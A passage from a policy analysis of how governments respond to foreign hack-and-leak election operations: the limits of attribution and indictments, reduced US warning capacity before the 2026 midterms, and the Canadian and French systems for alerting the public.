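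Attribution is also supposed to deter, because exposure by a government harms an operator that values secrecy. JISS argues that Iran is gradually giving up secrecy and using Handala's visibility to increase its psychological effect. If so, naming Iran harms it less than it once did, and may even add to Handala's reputation.

Indictments have a similar limit. Prosecutors have charged twelve GRU officers over the 2016 operation and three Iranians over the 2024 one, but the accused can avoid trial by staying out of reach. In August 2026 the United States announced new and updated charges against 17 people working with the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company, over hacks of universities, companies and government agencies (Vicens (2026), in *DOJ unseals new charges against 17 hackers in Iran-backed campaign*). Sanctions followed within a week, according to Starks (2026), in *Treasury sanctions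 alleged Iranian hackers as part of ‘economic D-Day’*. That case was about data theft and did not involve Handala, so it is weak evidence on whether charges discourage leaks. An indictment may be most useful as a record, since much of what outsiders know about the 2016 operation comes from one.

AI makes attribution harder if lone hackers can now run campaigns that would once have suggested a state was responsible. It also creates new evidence, because an operator who uses a commercial model leaves a record of requests with the company. Deterrence may work better on lone hackers than on intelligence officers, because French police, for example, can arrest a hacktivist who lives in France.

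### The reduction in American warnings

Governments can also warn potential targets and the public. The United States has cut back this work since 2025. In February of that year, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. In April, the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, and in August, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced cuts to its centre on foreign influence.

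The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had warned state and local election officials about foreign threats since 2018, lost about 1,000 employees. The administration also cut $10 million from two of its cybersecurity programmes. CISA published a 13-page election security plan on 24 September 2026, 40 days before the midterms, but the plan did not mention any specific threat from Russia, Iran or China in 2026. *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes* (2026), an Associated Press report in ABC News, describes the reactions. Nevada's secretary of state, Cisco Aguilar, said "yeah, nice effort". Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private security tests. Maine's secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, wanted the government to restore intelligence briefings about foreign adversaries.

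These three officials are Democrats. West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, Kris Warner, said some of CISA's help had continued throughout, including free security reviews of public websites. He acknowledged the cuts, but his office had hired a departing CISA adviser, which helped fill the gaps.

Other accounts support the critics. CNN interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts and reported that the channels for passing on warnings about foreign threats were at their weakest since the 2016 vote, according to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). Intelligence agencies were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, so the main problem was relaying what they knew. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that both technology companies and states had noticed the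 problem. *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026) described states making their own arrangements, partly because officials no longer trusted federal directives.

For hack-and-leak operations, the loss of briefings probably matters more than the loss of security tests. CISA's services to states mostly protect voting systems, but leakers usually steal from campaigns, politicians and journalists. A warning that a particular group is targeting personal accounts could help these targets, as well as an editor who receives an anonymous file.

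Voters also have to believe a warning. Before the midterms, senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees were preparing for the possibility that Trump would allege foreign interference to discredit unfavourable results, according to News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they're wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026). If voters expect a government to make such claims for its own benefit, they may dismiss an accurate attribution too.

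### Canada and France

Canada has tried to keep politicians out of deciding whether to tell the public about an incident. Under a 2019 protocol, a panel of five senior civil servants monitors threats during an election campaign. The panel informs the public if its members agree that an incident threatens the country's ability to hold a free and fair election. It made no such announcement in the 2019 or 2021 elections. The threshold protects the panel from seeming to take sides, but a leak could do a lot of damage without meeting it.

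During the 2025 election campaign, Canadian officials supplemented the panel with regular briefings, which informed voters without anyone having to declare that the election was in danger. The task force that monitors election threats, which includes RRM Canada, gave the briefings, and at one it described an operation on the Chinese app WeChat that concerned the prime minister, Mark Carney.

In 2017, the French election commission asked the media not to republish the Macron files in the final hours before the vote. In 2021, France created a permanent agency, Viginum, to detect foreign interference online. It operates under the prime minister's office and publishes technical reports on campaigns such as Storm-1516, a Russian operation that impersonates journalists.

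Both systems could work less well against a faster operation. The Macron files came out eleven days after the date of the newest stolen email, and a group using AI to sort a mailbox might need only two or three days. Officials could still publish a general warning in that time, but they would have little chance of establishing who was responsible. The French commission's request would also reach fewer of the places where people now look for leaks, because it was addressed to news organisations, and chatbots have no editors to receive such a request.
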